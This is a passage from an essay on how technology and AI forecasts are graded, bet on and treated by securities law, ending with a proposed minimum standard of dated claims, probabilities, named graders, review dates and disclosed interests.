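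In mid-2026, Brooks graded seven more of his predictions before their dates arrived (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026). One was that driverless taxis would not be operating in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so he reasonably counts the prediction as settled. He also set himself a harder test by counting taxis that get remote help from people as driverless. Nineteen predictions remain open, five of them about things he doesn't expect before 2050.

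The scorecard's weakness is that Brooks decides what his own words meant. He predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning", and he counts large language models as proving him right. But these are a form of deep learning, so an outside grader might well have marked the prediction wrong. He has also added a category called "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but aren't what companies had promised, such as Waymo's robotaxis, which rely on human helpers. The distinction is useful, but he introduced it seven years after making the predictions.

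Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions also tend to be safe. He now thinks his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, were wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark both predictions "not wrong" because he said only that the events wouldn't happen sooner. His record is good evidence that he resists hype, but weaker evidence that he can predict when something will happen.

The State of AI Report (2026) makes about ten predictions a year and publishes a reason for each grade. By July 2026, it had 31 hits in 59 predictions, or 53 percent. Adding the ten predictions from 2025 lowered this to 48 percent. Two of those ten were hits and five were partial hits, so the score for that year is 20 percent if only full hits count and 45 percent if each partial hit counts as half.

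The authors say that their misses are more about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, they predicted that within a year someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. This did happen, but later. The authors count the prediction as a miss because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast", whereas Tetlock's experts might have used the timing as an excuse. This is admirable, though the authors' predictions look only a year ahead.

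Outsiders run the AI Forecast Ledger, which gives the forecaster's words, the grading rule and archived copies of the evidence. Two AI models also check its verdicts. These checks can catch a misread source but not a questionable grading rule, such as judging Hinton's forecast about radiologists by jobs alone.

The Ledger leaves out quiet predictions and doesn't always record how confident the forecaster was. It credits Yudkowsky with predicting the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, but he had given this at least a 16 percent chance, so he may well have thought it unlikely. Paul Christiano, on the other side of the bet, had said 8 percent. At 16 percent, Yudkowsky's Brier score would be 0.71 and Christiano's 0.85, both of which are poor.

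Bets force people to agree on terms, and careless predictions can lose them money. The economist Bryan Caplan won more than twenty public bets without a loss, mostly by betting against dramatic change. For instance, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020, a month after the deadline. This record shows good judgement about which enthusiasts to bet against, but always predicting no change would have won many of the same bets.

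In January 2023 Caplan bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett $500 at even odds that no AI would get A's on five of six of his economics exams by January 2029. ChatGPT had just got a D on one. About two months later GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, and Caplan wrote that he would probably lose. He had applied a betting habit that had won before to a field that was changing quickly, and the bet made this obvious much sooner than an essay would have.

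Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor shows that a bet can also work over a long period. In 2002 each staked $10,000, with the winnings going to charity, on whether a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Three judges will each spend two hours questioning the computer and two hours with each of three people. To pass, the computer must fool at least two judges and be ranked at least as human as two of the people. These rules will probably prevent most of the arguments that Kurzweil's other predictions have caused. But $10,000 is little compared with what a famous forecaster can earn from books and lectures in 27 years.

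People can bet even on an extinction forecast if the pessimist gets the money first. In 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still living on the Earth's surface in 2030. Ignoring interest, this is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance of disaster is above 50 percent. But doubling over 13 years equals interest of about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, so someone who would otherwise borrow at a higher rate could take the bet without believing in the disaster.

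### What the law punishes

American securities law does more to protect forecasts than to punish bad ones. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies a "safe harbor" when investors sue over forward-looking statements. A company is protected if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, it is protected unless the investors prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. Brown says that companies that attach such warnings to their forecasts "want their cake and they want to eat it too". Brown quotes a press release of January 2000 from the parent company of Celera Genomics, which was racing to sequence the human genome. The release listed risks near the end, including that there was "no precedent" for Celera's business plan.

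The courts also protect "puffery", meaning optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. A company can therefore safely say it will transform transport, and it can usually promise a million driverless taxis by next year if it adds warnings. The main legal risk comes from false statements about the present. These rules are sensible if the aim is to punish lying, since companies that had to pay for every honest mistake would stop publishing forecasts, but they give companies little reason to forecast well.

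In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla did not launch a robotaxi service until 2025, and then only a small one with employees in the cars. Shareholders sued over several years of statements about self-driving, but a federal judge in California dismissed their complaint in September 2024. She held that some of the statements were protected by law because they concerned future plans, and that the shareholders had not adequately shown the others to be false. Customers have had more success suing over statements about the present. In 2025 another judge let Californian buyers sue as a group over Tesla's statements that its cars already had the hardware they needed to drive themselves.

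The safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings, when a company first sells its shares to the public. Investors arguably need more protection at that stage because they have few earlier forecasts to check. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research in a filing for its stock market debut. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing without proving the company meant to deceive them. However, the Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company hides important facts about its basis. Anthropic's forecast is also so vague that an investor would struggle to show it had failed.

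Warnings can also be used in court against the companies whose leaders give them. On 12 November 2026, according to Claims Journal, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. The plaintiffs want to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, and they cite statements by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. It seems fair to ask people to act on their stated beliefs. But if the suit succeeds, lawyers may advise other executives to keep their fears to themselves, and the public would lose warnings that are unusually credible because they go against the speaker's interest.

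### A minimum standard

However, warnings can serve the speaker's interest. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well in the media. An organisation that works on AI safety may raise more money when people are afraid. Optimists have interests too. Kurzweil, who forecasts rapid gains in life expectancy, co-founded a company that sold longevity supplements. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027, started a fund that invests in the growth of AI and managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025. The fund loses money if he is badly wrong, but it can profit long before AGI arrives if other investors come to agree with him.

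People who know a technology well often have money in it, and that doesn't make their forecasts wrong. Brooks tells readers about his own robot companies when he criticises other people's robots, and his experience with those companies gives him good reason to doubt that robots can cope with a cluttered home. But readers need to know about such interests to decide how much weight to give a forecaster's word. *Technology Futures*, from Germany's national academy of engineering, acatech, also calls for authors to disclose their values, agendas and interests.

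Anyone who publishes a long-range forecast could reasonably be expected to provide five things: a dated claim with resolution criteria, a probability, a named grader, a review date, and a statement of interests. The head of a robot company might write:

> There is a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2036 at least a million American homes will have a robot that folds laundry and loads a dishwasher without remote help. If nobody publishes a count, the result will depend on a survey of 5,000 homes. A university robotics department has agreed to grade this forecast and will review progress in January 2030 and January 2033. I own 4 percent of a company that makes home robots.

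The grader should be an institution that is likely to outlast the forecast, and the forecaster should pay for the grading in advance. Otherwise the forecast may go unchecked for decades, as the famous ones of the 1960s did. Early reviews give the forecaster a date on which to publish a new probability and explain the change, though they can't settle the forecast. A warning needs two probabilities for the predicted outcome, one if people act on the warning and one if they don't.

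A paragraph like this takes perhaps an hour to write, and most forecasters will have little reason to bother unless someone insists. Funders are best placed to insist, since they can hold back part of a grant until the grader has agreed to the terms. Newspaper editors and conference organisers could ask for the same details, and present a forecast that lacks them as the forecaster's opinion.
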